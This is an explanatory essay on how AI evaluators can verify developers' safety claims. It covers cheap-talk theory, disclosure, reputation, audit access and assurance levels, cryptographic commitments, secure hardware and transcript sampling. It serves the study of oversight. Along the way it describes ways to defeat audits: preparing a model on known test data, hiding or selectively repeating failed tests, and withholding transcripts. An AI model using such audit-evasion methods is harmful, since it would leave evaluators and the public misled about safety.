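Economists call free, unverifiable statements "cheap talk". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In its best-known example, applied here to AI, only the developer knows how safe its AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest and every value is equally likely. The developer sends a message, and the evaluator then estimates the AI model's safety. The evaluator wants the estimate to be as close to the truth as possible, while the developer wants it to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, *b*. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the one it wanted. The bias *b* measures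 how far the two parties' interests diverge, and a developer with a *b* of zero shares the evaluator's goal.

Exact figures are not credible here. If the evaluator believed them, a developer with a model at 0.60 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.65. The evaluator would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the developer would report 0.70, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender can still convey some information by dividing the scale into ranges and reporting only which range contains the true value. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) shows that the original proof contained some incorrect statements but that the theorem is correct.

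With a bias of 0.05, the developer can send at most three distinguishable messages, labeled here "poor" (0 to 0.13), "fair" (0.13 to 0.47) and "good" (0.47 to 1). The evaluator's best estimate is the midpoint of the message's range, so the three messages lead to estimates of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. If the model is really at 0.40, the developer would like an estimate of 0.45. "Fair" leads to an estimate 0.15 below that and "good" to one 0.28 above it, so the developer truthfully chooses "fair". The messages are believable because the only available exaggeration is larger than the developer wants.

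The cut-off points limit the number of messages. At each one, the developer must be indifferent between the message below and the message above, so every range must be 4*b* wider than the one beneath it. With *N* ranges, these extra widths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The scale has length 1 and the lowest range needs some width too, so the maximum number of messages is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.05, the extra widths total 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. The three ranges share the remaining 0.4 equally, which makes the lowest about 0.13 wide.

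| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Range of the most favourable message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

At a bias of 0.25, even two messages would use up the whole scale, so the evaluator learns nothing from the developer's words. The numbers in the table are upper limits, because the evaluator can always ignore the developer, and the developer can respond by sending messages that carry no information.

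The most favourable message is the vaguest. "Good" covers more than half the safety scale, so a developer would use it for both a mediocre model and a nearly perfect one. "Poor" is much more precise, since a developer with a better model would not want to call it poor. An evaluator that cannot check anything should therefore learn more from hearing "poor" than "good". This result assumes that the developer already knows how safe its model is. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, found that higher recommendations can be the more precise ones if the sender first chooses what to learn, as a developer does when it decides which tests to run.

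Developers also lose by not being believed. With a bias of 0.05, the evaluator's average squared error is about 0.016 with the three messages, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing. The developer's average loss is about 0.018. If it could commit to reporting the exact truth, its loss would be only 0.0025, because the evaluator's estimate would always be 0.05 away from the one the developer wants. A developer that does not yet know how its model will turn out therefore has a reason to want outside checks, even though it may regret them once the results arrive.

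The model makes a favorable assumption about developers, which is that they want only a limited exaggeration. This is plausible for a company that would bear some of the losses from an accident. A company that gained from a higher estimate regardless of the truth would always send the message that produced the highest estimate, so the evaluator would learn nothing from it. The evaluator also has to know *b*, which it can only infer from the developer's conduct and circumstances.

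*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) showed that a receiver's private information can make the sender's messages less informative. One likely reason is that a receiver with its own evidence reacts less to each message, which tempts the sender to exaggerate more. Running its own tests will often help an evaluator, but the evaluator cannot assume that the developer's reports will be as informative as they would have been without those tests.

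In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that an AI company's explicit commitment to behave ethically cannot by itself signal ethical intent, because the companies that make such commitments would have to reliably behave ethically. She asks how hard it would be to send any given signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. She also notes that a company may be unable to send more demanding signals and still compete.

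### How scepticism can force disclosure

In theory, receivers can learn much more when they can verify the sender's claims. Suppose ten developers each have a verified safety score, a different whole number from 1 to 10, and each can publish its score or stay silent but cannot lie. Each wants evaluators to rate its model as highly as possible. If all ten stayed silent, evaluators would assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with scores from 6 to 10 would do better to publish. Evaluators would then know that the silent ones had scores from 1 to 5, with an average of 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 would publish next, then the one with a 3, and then the one with a 2. Only the developer with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and evaluators could infer its score from its silence.

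Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, developed the argument. Milgrom's main example is a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about a product, but Milgrom also had regulated firms and their regulators in mind. The salesman's report can be as vague as he likes, but it must be true. If he said that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, for instance, a wary buyer would conclude that it does not exceed the standard by much.

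Milgrom proved that if the buyer responds sensibly to each report, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision. The salesman can always show all his data, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. But a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves must be right on average, and he couldn't be if his opinion were sometimes too high and never too low. Each report therefore leaves the buyer with the opinion he would have formed from the full data.

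This is the best theoretical case for information-based trust. The salesman wants to sell more however bad the product is, so cheap talk from him would convey nothing. With verifiable data, the buyer learns everything he needs without liking the salesman or sharing any goal with him. If the same held for AI, an evaluator could announce that it would treat every missing result as a failure and wait for the developer to send the results.

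### When silence is ambiguous

Milgrom pointed out that his argument relies on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". An evaluator can repeat a test that a developer has reported, but is far less likely to know about every test the developer ran.

Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. If the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any information, a sender with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates this with a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but stays silent after a bad one, and the buyer cannot tell whether silence follows a bad result or an inconclusive test.

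A developer can hide more in this way when the evaluator is less sure that a result exists. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and that a test identifies them perfectly, but that a developer cannot prove it has not run the test. If the evaluator is sure the developer ran it, silence means the model is dangerous. If the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer ran it, the chance of danger after silence is 71%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance, the chance of danger is only 33%, not far above the initial 20%. A reliable record of which tests the developer ran would restore the pressure to disclose, even if it contained no results.

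Disclosure can also harm the developer, as Robert Verrecchia showed in a 1983 model. Suppose that publishing a score hurts each of the ten developers as much as losing two points. Those with a 6 or more still publish, but the rest do not. Evaluators credit each silent developer with a 3, the average of their scores. The developer with a 5 gains nothing by publishing, because losing two points would also leave it with a 3. For an AI developer, the harm could come from revealing a trade secret to a rival, or from an admission that a plaintiff could use in court. An evaluator that knows about these risks cannot treat every refusal as proof of a bad score, and a developer with something worse to hide can give the same excuse.

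An evaluator's limited time also restricts what a developer discloses. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of a salesman's observations, and found that the salesman may then report the most favourable ones. If an evaluator knows there are ten test reports but has time for only three, and the developer shows it scores of 95, 92 and 90, the evaluator can assume that none of the other seven exceeds 90. But those seven could all be 89 or all be 20, and an evaluator that does not know how many reports there are cannot tell how selective the developer has been.

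Finally, receivers may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. If unravelling were complete, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender was silent. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers guessed too high after silence. If receivers guess 2.5 after silence, for example, a sender with a 1 or a 2 is better off saying nothing.

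The senders seem to have withheld information deliberately, since how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were accurate on average. Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism among receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Professional evaluators are presumably warier than laboratory volunteers, but they often lack feedback too, because an evaluator that was too lenient about a missing test may never learn the result.

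### What a reported pass is worth

So far, the sender could not lie about the data it disclosed. But evaluators often receive results they have not reproduced, and then they also have to allow for false reports. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A model passes if the test does not flag it.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass. Of the 800 safe models, 720 pass. If developers report every result honestly, an evaluator will hear of 740 passes, 20 of them from dangerous models, so a reported pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2.7%.

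Now suppose developers report 30% of failures as passes. The reported passes will include another 54 dangerous models and 24 safe ones, which makes 74 dangerous models out of 818. A model reported as passing now has a 9% chance of being dangerous, more than three times as high as before, although the test and the wording of the report are the same. The table shows the result for other rates of false reporting.

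| Failures reported as passes | Chance of danger after a reported pass |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 9.0% |
| 60% | 14.3% |
| All | 20.0% |

Selective repetition, as in the earlier example of ten runs, has a similar effect. If a developer quietly repeats each failed test once and reports the second result, a model reported as passing has a 4.6% chance of being dangerous, assuming chance alone decides which runs a model passes.

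The 30% could also describe the evaluator's doubt about a single developer. If the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer reports every failure as a pass and a 70% chance that it is completely honest, one reported pass again leaves a 9% chance of danger.

The evaluator can do this calculation only if it knows the 30% figure, which describes the process that produced the report. It cannot learn the figure from the report itself, because an honest pass and a false one read the same. Any further evidence would also have to be checked. If the evaluator asked the developer how it handles failures, the answer would be another report from the same developer. If it asked for the minutes of the meeting that approved the results, it would need to know whether they were complete. If an outside auditor examined the procedure, the evaluator would need to know how often such auditors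 miss something and who chose the files that this one saw.

Despite this regress, an evaluator can make good use of a report even when it knows that the process behind the report is imperfect. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows this with an example in which a country's leader commissions a report on the economy from the central bank to persuade a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm makes a large investment only if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good. The leader announces in advance how the bank will prepare the report. With some probability the bank follows the announced method, and otherwise the leader secretly dictates the result.

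When the bank always follows the method, the leader chooses a fairly uninformative one. The bank reports good news in three-quarters of good economies but also in a quarter of bad ones, which is just accurate enough to persuade the firm to make a large investment. The firm's expected profit is no higher than with no report. Now suppose the leader dictates the result a third of the time. The original method would no longer convince the firm, so the leader asks for one that reveals the state of the economy exactly. Even allowing for interference, the firm can then infer a 75% chance of a good economy from good news, and its expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If interference becomes any more likely, however, no method can persuade the firm to make the large investment.

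By analogy, an evaluator known to be sceptical might get a developer to agree to a stricter test. Even partial independence can be valuable. Lipnowski and colleagues cite Min's result that, in the cheap-talk example with a number between 0 and 1, both parties gain if there is some chance that the sender has to keep to a reporting plan announced beforehand. But in all these calculations the receiver already knows how likely interference is. The firm can correct for a bank that yields to pressure a third of the time, but it could not do so if it had only the bank's assurance that it seldom yields.

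### What adequate information includes

To interpret a report, an evaluator has to compare how likely that report would be if the model were dangerous with how likely it would be if the model were safe. In the example above, developers who report honestly report a pass for 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If they hide 30% of failures, those figures rise to 37% and 93%. The comparison depends on how developers report results as well as on the test, so an evaluator that knows only the test's properties cannot interpret the report.

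Information is adequate for a decision if the evaluator would reach the same verdict under every account of the reporting process that it cannot rule out. Suppose it is willing to clear a model if the chance of danger is 5% or less. It then does not have to prove that the developer is perfectly honest, but it must be able to rule out that the developer reports more than about 10% of failures as passes. If it can only establish that the rate is below 30%, its information is inadequate for this decision, though it may be adequate for a less dangerous use of the model. To meet this standard, an evaluator will normally need to know:

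- which model, version and settings the results describe, and how accurate the test is
- which relevant tests and incidents there were, including those that the developer left out of its report
- how the developer turned results into a report, including any repeated tests and the rules for deciding which results counted
- on what evidence, apart from the developer's word, it can rely for each of these

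If an evaluator doubts a developer's report, it may also doubt any assurance the developer offers in support. The evaluator can stop asking for further assurances when it reaches evidence that it observed or produced itself, or that the developer could not have falsified undetected. Technical methods can supply some evidence of this kind, such as records that nobody can alter unnoticed. An evaluator does not need such evidence for every line of a report, but if it has none, its estimate of the developer's honesty rests only on what the developer has told it.

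A short list of every test the developer started might do more to meet this standard than 10,000 pages of results the developer selected, if the list comes from a source the developer doesn't control.

### Can reputation close the gap?

Repeated dealings could make a developer honest even where the evaluator cannot check its reports, because a developer that misleads an evaluator this year may not be believed next year. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) illustrates this with a game by the economist David Kreps. One player decides whether to trust another, who can honour the trust or abuse it. If they play only once, the second player gains by abusing trust, so the first does not offer it. Trust becomes reasonable if the game is likely enough to be repeated, because the second player can then build a reputation worth protecting.

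Markets for ordinary goods can work in the same way. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the model in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981). In that model, sellers keep quality high now for the sake of later profits, because they expect to charge more than their marginal cost in future.

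Buyers usually find out about poor quality by using the product, but an evaluator may never learn that a report was false. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by hiding a failed test and lose $2 billion in future business if the truth came out. Hiding the test loses money on average only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If the stakes are the same for an internal incident that outsiders would discover 5% of the time, the expected loss is $100 million, so the developer still gains by hiding it. Fines for false statements would increase the developer's loss if it were caught, but they too depend on somebody discovering the lie.

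Reputation therefore makes some claims more believable than others. If a developer states that its chatbot refuses to give instructions for making explosives, millions of users will soon test the claim. But if it makes a false statement about what an unreleased model did in an internal trial, few people outside the company could ever contradict it. Evaluators most need help with claims of this second kind, where a good reputation is the weakest evidence of the developer's honesty.

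A long record of passes may count against a developer. In the earlier example, an honest developer would report failures for 26% of its models, so it has about a 5% chance of reporting ten passes in a row, whereas a developer that reports every failure as a pass is certain to do so. An evaluator that initially saw a 30% chance of such dishonesty should be about 90% sure of it after the tenth pass, assuming the evaluator was right about how many models are dangerous and the developer has not become better at making safe ones.

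A developer that hides only 30% of its failures is harder to catch. It would report failures for 18% of its models instead of the correct 26%, and an evaluator would need about 300 reports to tell the two rates apart with no more than a 5% chance of error either way. The evaluator would also need to know the correct rate from some other source. An evaluator with many reports can therefore learn something about the process behind them, but only by using information that the developer did not supply.

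Reputation is also a weaker safeguard when the stakes are higher. Kreps's argument holds only if future dealings are worth more than the gain from one betrayal. A developer that believes the next model will decide which company dominates the industry may reasonably care little about how evaluators will treat it five years later.

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a condition for trust. In James's account of Coleman's condition, one should trust another party if the probability that it is trustworthy, multiplied by the potential gain, exceeds the probability that it is not, multiplied by the potential loss. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do a hundred times as much harm as correctly clearing a safe one does good, the evaluator needs to be more than 99% sure that the developer is trustworthy. Few records of past honesty could justify that much confidence about a situation the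 developer has never faced.

Theory also offers some support for the hope that repeated dealings produce full honesty. Kolotilin and Li (2019), in *Relational Communication*, studied a sender and receiver who meet repeatedly and can make voluntary payments to each other. They found that full disclosure by the sender is always possible, although a vaguer arrangement is sometimes better for the parties. Their model depends on the payments, which help to signal what the sender knows and to motivate the receiver. An evaluator that refuses developers' money to protect its independence could not adopt this arrangement as it stands.

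James's own model suggests a more modest use for reputation, in combination with checks. He considers an employer who can either trust an employee or pay to monitor them. Employees differ in how much breaking a promise troubles them, and the employer cannot see this directly. An unmonitored employee does the agreed work only if breaking the promise would trouble them more than the work does. If the employer has some chance of catching a shirker and withholding the wage, less scrupulous employees will do the work as well, so the employer needs less confidence in the employee's character even though the monitoring is imperfect. An evaluator could benefit similarly by checking a few of a developer's claims at random, as long as the developer cannot predict which ones and the evaluator can check any of them.

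## How can developer-supplied data be checked?

Evaluators can check a developer's data in many ways, from reading its documents closely to working inside the company for years. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) proposed audit trails, third-party auditors and other mechanisms that would let developers show they are trustworthy through behaviour outsiders could verify. The paper left developers' motives mostly out of scope, so its proposals amount to an early plan for information-based trust. Such a plan is limited by what each check can establish without relying on the developer's word.

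### From documents to continuous access

The easiest check is to read the developer's documents for contradictions, though it also relies most on the developer's word. Simple arithmetic catches some errors. For example, a report that gives a pass rate of 87.3% on 500 questions contains an error, because 436 correct answers would be 87.2% and 437 would be 87.4%. An evaluator can also compare a public safety report with internal memos, or a release policy with the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. But consistency is weak evidence of truth, since a developer that invents a figure can repeat it in every document.

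An evaluator can re-run a reported test to see whether the model it received gets a similar score. A small difference may be due to chance, especially if the test has few questions. If a model's true pass rate is 90%, two honest runs of 100 randomly chosen questions each will differ by five points or more over a quarter of the time. With 2,000 questions in each run, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. A similar score makes it unlikely that the developer invented the original, but it doesn't show whether the developer ran other tests without reporting them, or whether customers will get the same model.

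An evaluator that writes its own tests doesn't depend on the developer's choice of questions. Even with black-box access, it can show that a model has a dangerous ability by producing one example, but showing that the model lacks the ability is much harder. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that sort. A product that handles ten million such prompts a day could still fail almost 10,000 times, and an attacker would not choose prompts at random.

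Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box testers cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The table shows the levels of access they distinguish.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this makes possible |
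|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of its choice | Test sets, and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use this information |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model's internals, but no copy of its weights | Much stronger attacks, study of internal activity, further training |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | The same, and the evaluator can copy the weights |
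| Outside-the-box | Training methods, code, data, documents and internal test results | Tracing a flaw to its cause, and testing what the developer did not |

White-box attacks are stronger because the evaluator can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search systematically for a harmful prompt. Training the model further on a few examples can show whether it still has a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) argues that evaluators who can inspect a model's internals may also find harmful abilities that appear only in some settings.

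Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can compare the answers that self-described conservatives and liberals receive, but only on a limited number of questions. A white-box tester could check whether the model's internal activity contains a trace of the user's politics. If a program trained to find such a trace finds none, that is stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way, although the program may have been too weak to detect it. Even complete access to one model does not show an evaluator what the developer's other models did or how its staff responded to a failed test.

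Raw logs can help an evaluator check a developer's report, because they record events as they happen. If a developer reported only the best of ten runs, the log should contain the other nine. This works only if the developer kept adequate records, which is why Avin and colleagues called for common standards for audit trails. The evaluator also has to consider whether anyone edited the logs or left some out.

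Interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down, such as a failed test that is missing from the logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that auditors interview staff in several departments to learn how a company makes decisions in practice. Evaluators still have to rely on what people tell them, but an engineer's account is not the company's official one, and evaluators can ask several people the same question separately. Employees can also forget, guess or keep quiet because they fear for their jobs.

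With continuous access, an evaluator can see results before the company decides which ones to report, and can notice when an old finding no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may change a filter, give the model a new tool or rewrite its standing instructions. They suggest thorough assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as releases, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An evaluator with continuous access still relies on the monitoring to work and on the developer not to do important work outside the monitored systems.

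### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these checks into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Higher levels require more time and access, and rely less on the developer's good faith. The last column gives their assessment in January 2026.

| Level | What it requires | Deception it should withstand | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
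| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with and without safety filters; written statements and some internal documents | None. Auditors take the developer's statements largely at face value. | Achievable, with early pilots completed |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use; interviews | Cherry-picked results in the areas examined, but not active or sophisticated deception | Early to mid-2026 |
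| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs, but not compromised monitoring or collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; tests of the hardware; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception by a well-resourced developer, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

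The dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would presumably carry out such audits, so they may benefit if more are done.

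They described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice. Most evaluators at the time had only black-box access, and they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the few AAL-1 assessments. METR's embedded team at Anthropic now seems to exceed AAL-1 in some respects, but the limits on what it can see keep it short of AAL-3.

An AAL-2 auditor draws its conclusions mainly from direct evidence, but it assumes that the areas it samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it. Both assumptions are least safe when a developer has much to gain from a favourable report. In those cases, an evaluator that relies on information alone would need something closer to AAL-3 or AAL-4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

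### Is the model tested the model released?

A thorough test is of little use to customers if the developer then releases a different model. At AAL-2, auditors would look for a swap by comparing statistical patterns in the behaviour of the tested and released models. The comparison might miss a small change, and auditors would have to repeat it whenever they wanted to check that the model was still the same.

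Cryptography offers a more exact method. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A cryptographic commitment can combine the file with a secret random number before computing the fingerprint. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file, and binding, so that its maker cannot later claim it stood for a different file.

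A developer and an evaluator could use a commitment as follows:

1. The developer computes a commitment to its model's weights and publishes it.
2. The evaluator chooses its questions and tests the model, with evidence that the committed weights produced the answers.
3. The evaluator publishes the result next to the commitment.
4. After the release, customers receive evidence that their answers come from the same committed weights.

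A developer that releases a different model cannot supply valid evidence in the fourth step. The commitment fixes which weights the evidence must be about, but it does not provide the evidence. An evaluator with white-box access can recompute the fingerprint and run the test on its own computers, but customers cannot inspect a model on the developer's server.

The developer should also commit to a model before it learns anything about the test data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer that knew the test data in advance could prepare a model that scored over 99% in the audit but under 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography still worked correctly, since the developer released the model that the auditor had tested. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.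 They propose using test data that is independent of the model and its training, and drawing fresh data for each audit if the developer learns much about the old data.

A commitment to the weights also leaves out the filters, tools and standing instructions around the model, which can change how it behaves. The developer could commit to these too, but then every correction to a filter would require a new commitment. Somebody would have to decide which changes are large enough that the evaluator should repeat its tests.

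### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure hardware is one way to link answers to committed weights. Some processors can run programs in a trusted execution environment, an area with encrypted memory designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or altering what is inside. The chip can also issue an attestation, a statement of which program it is running, signed with a key that never leaves the chip.

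*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype built on this principle. The developer sends its encrypted model to the shielded area, and the evaluator sends its encrypted test. The chip runs the test, releases only an overall score and signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log. When a customer later asks the model a question, a shielded area loads the model, checks its fingerprint against the log and stops if they don't match. The customer receives an attestation along with the answer.

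The prototype used a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the uncompressed model on a graphics chip produced 202 per second at $0.12 per 100,000. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version for suitable graphics chips could cost as little as five times as much as ordinary use. The compressed model also scored lower on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 51.4% against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though other settings differed too. A compressed model's score may therefore not describe the original well.

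Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could run the audit on chips from several makers and let each party choose which attestation to believe. But the model and the test would then be on several chips, and one flawed chip would be enough to leak them.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker. It convinces the receiver that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it would show that the hidden weights behind a given commitment produce a given answer to a given question.

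The main obstacle has been the time such proofs take. *DiFR* (2025) describes them as impractical for real products and cites an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate multiplies zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds by 2,000, as if every token needed a separate proof. But the figures in *Sable* (2026) imply that those 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens together. If one proof can cover a whole answer, proving it would take about 13 minutes.

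The system that *Sable* introduces is 40 to 64 times as fast per parameter and token as zkLLM, partly because it ran on a faster chip. At that rate, a proof for 2,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters would take less than a minute. The system is not zero-knowledge, so it does not guarantee that the weights stay secret. FlashProve, another recent system, is zero-knowledge and about as fast per active parameter, at least for texts of 1,024 tokens.

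Proving every answer would still take a lot of computation for a service with millions of users, so some researchers propose checking only a sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to its model when it launches a service and records about a kilobyte of data per token. Auditors then check randomly chosen answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes sampling within a single answer. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in the calculation. The checker then follows a random path from the output back to the input, testing whether each value is consistent with the values used to compute it. This method assumes that the commitment to the weights is correct.

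Similar methods could test claims about how a developer trained a model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the developer record fingerprints at many points during the run, so that secure hardware can later rerun selected blocks of training and compare the results. This could show that the recorded training took place as described, but not that the developer did no other training.

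Most of these methods are still being researched. Evaluators mostly query models on the developer's servers, and a few have deeper access. Secure hardware has reached the pilot stage. Brundage and colleagues report that the privacy-software group OpenMined tested it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The proof systems and sampling schemes are prototypes or proposals.

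### Sampling transcripts

Evaluators can already check developer-supplied data by random sampling, which needs no special hardware. Suppose a developer hands over 1,000 transcripts of a model's work in internal trials, having altered 20 of them to hide misbehaviour, and that the evaluator would recognise an altered transcript if it read one. A random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing any given altered transcript, and about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of missing all 20. The evaluator therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one altered transcript by reading a tenth of the material.

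The result depends heavily on how many transcripts the developer altered. With five alterations, the chance of finding at least one falls to 41%, and with one, to 10%. A developer hiding a single very serious incident is therefore likely to go undetected, even though that incident may matter more than 20 minor ones. The result also depends on how well the evaluator recognises alterations. If it noticed only half of the altered transcripts it read, its chance of catching at least one of the 20 would fall from 88% to about 64%.

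The evaluator must also choose the sample itself, and the developer must not be able to change the transcripts afterwards. Otherwise the developer could alter transcripts and then restore the originals of any the evaluator requests. Preventing this takes little effort. The developer commits to the full set of transcripts, the evaluator picks 100 at random, and the developer must then produce files that match the commitment.

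### What the developer never handed over

Now suppose that the developer had 1,020 transcripts and withheld the worst 20 instead of altering them. The 1,000 it hands over are all genuine, so reading a sample, or even all of them, will not reveal the omission. To check whether a set is complete, an evaluator has to compare it with something the developer did not select.

The developer could record its tests in a log where each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so deleting or changing an old entry creates a mismatch. If the developer sends the newest fingerprint to the evaluator every evening, it cannot alter entries from earlier days without being caught. But it can still run a test on a machine that is not connected to the log. The evaluator could guard against this for some tests by supplying testing software that reports each run as it starts, though the developer might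 use other software for the tests it wanted to hide.

Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power to see whether its declared activities explain the total. If a developer's chips ran for a total of one million hours in a month and its disclosed activities accounted for 970,000, the remaining 30,000 would need an explanation. This method is better at exposing a hidden training run, which takes a lot of computing power, than a hidden incident, which may take a few minutes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to take claims about computing use on trust.

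People can reveal omissions that are too small to show up in such accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for reporting concealment. An employee who remembers an incident can tell an evaluator what to ask for, even if the company deleted every record of it. Employees' silence is much weaker evidence that nothing was omitted, since perhaps only two or three of them would have known.

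Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. This works only for records the auditor knows exist.

An evaluator may be able to limit how much it could have missed, even though it probably cannot prove that it has seen everything. For example, Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-3 is that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A similar limit would be harder to establish for incidents, because an incident can be serious without using much computing power or leaving a long record.

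### Privacy on both sides

Many of these checks run into the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe, because each side needs information that the other has reason to keep private.

A developer that gives an evaluator access to a model's internals wants assurance that the evaluator will handle them securely and stay within the agreed limits. The developer could watch the evaluator work, but this could reveal the test questions. Some of these, such as questions about cyberattacks, could also be dangerous if they leaked.

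Evaluators may also need to hide how they calculate scores. If a developer knows that an evaluator will judge a filter only by the share of harmful requests it blocks, the developer can get a high score by making the filter block nearly every request.

Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers, an arrangement that protects the developer much better than the evaluator because the developer could record the questions. Some developers promise certain customers that they retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on "semi-private" questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers.

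Bucknall and colleagues considered several remedies. A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the test and tell each side what it needed to know, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptographic proofs had so far protected only the model, because the proposals reviewed in their paper assumed that the developer could see the whole audit. An early demonstration of secure hardware partly protected both sides, but it handled only standard tests and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

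The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues comes closer to a solution, because it hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. But it releases only an overall score, and an evaluator needs to see a model's strange answer to find out why the model gave it and to ask a follow-up question. This kind of secure hardware therefore suits fixed tests much better than open-ended investigation.

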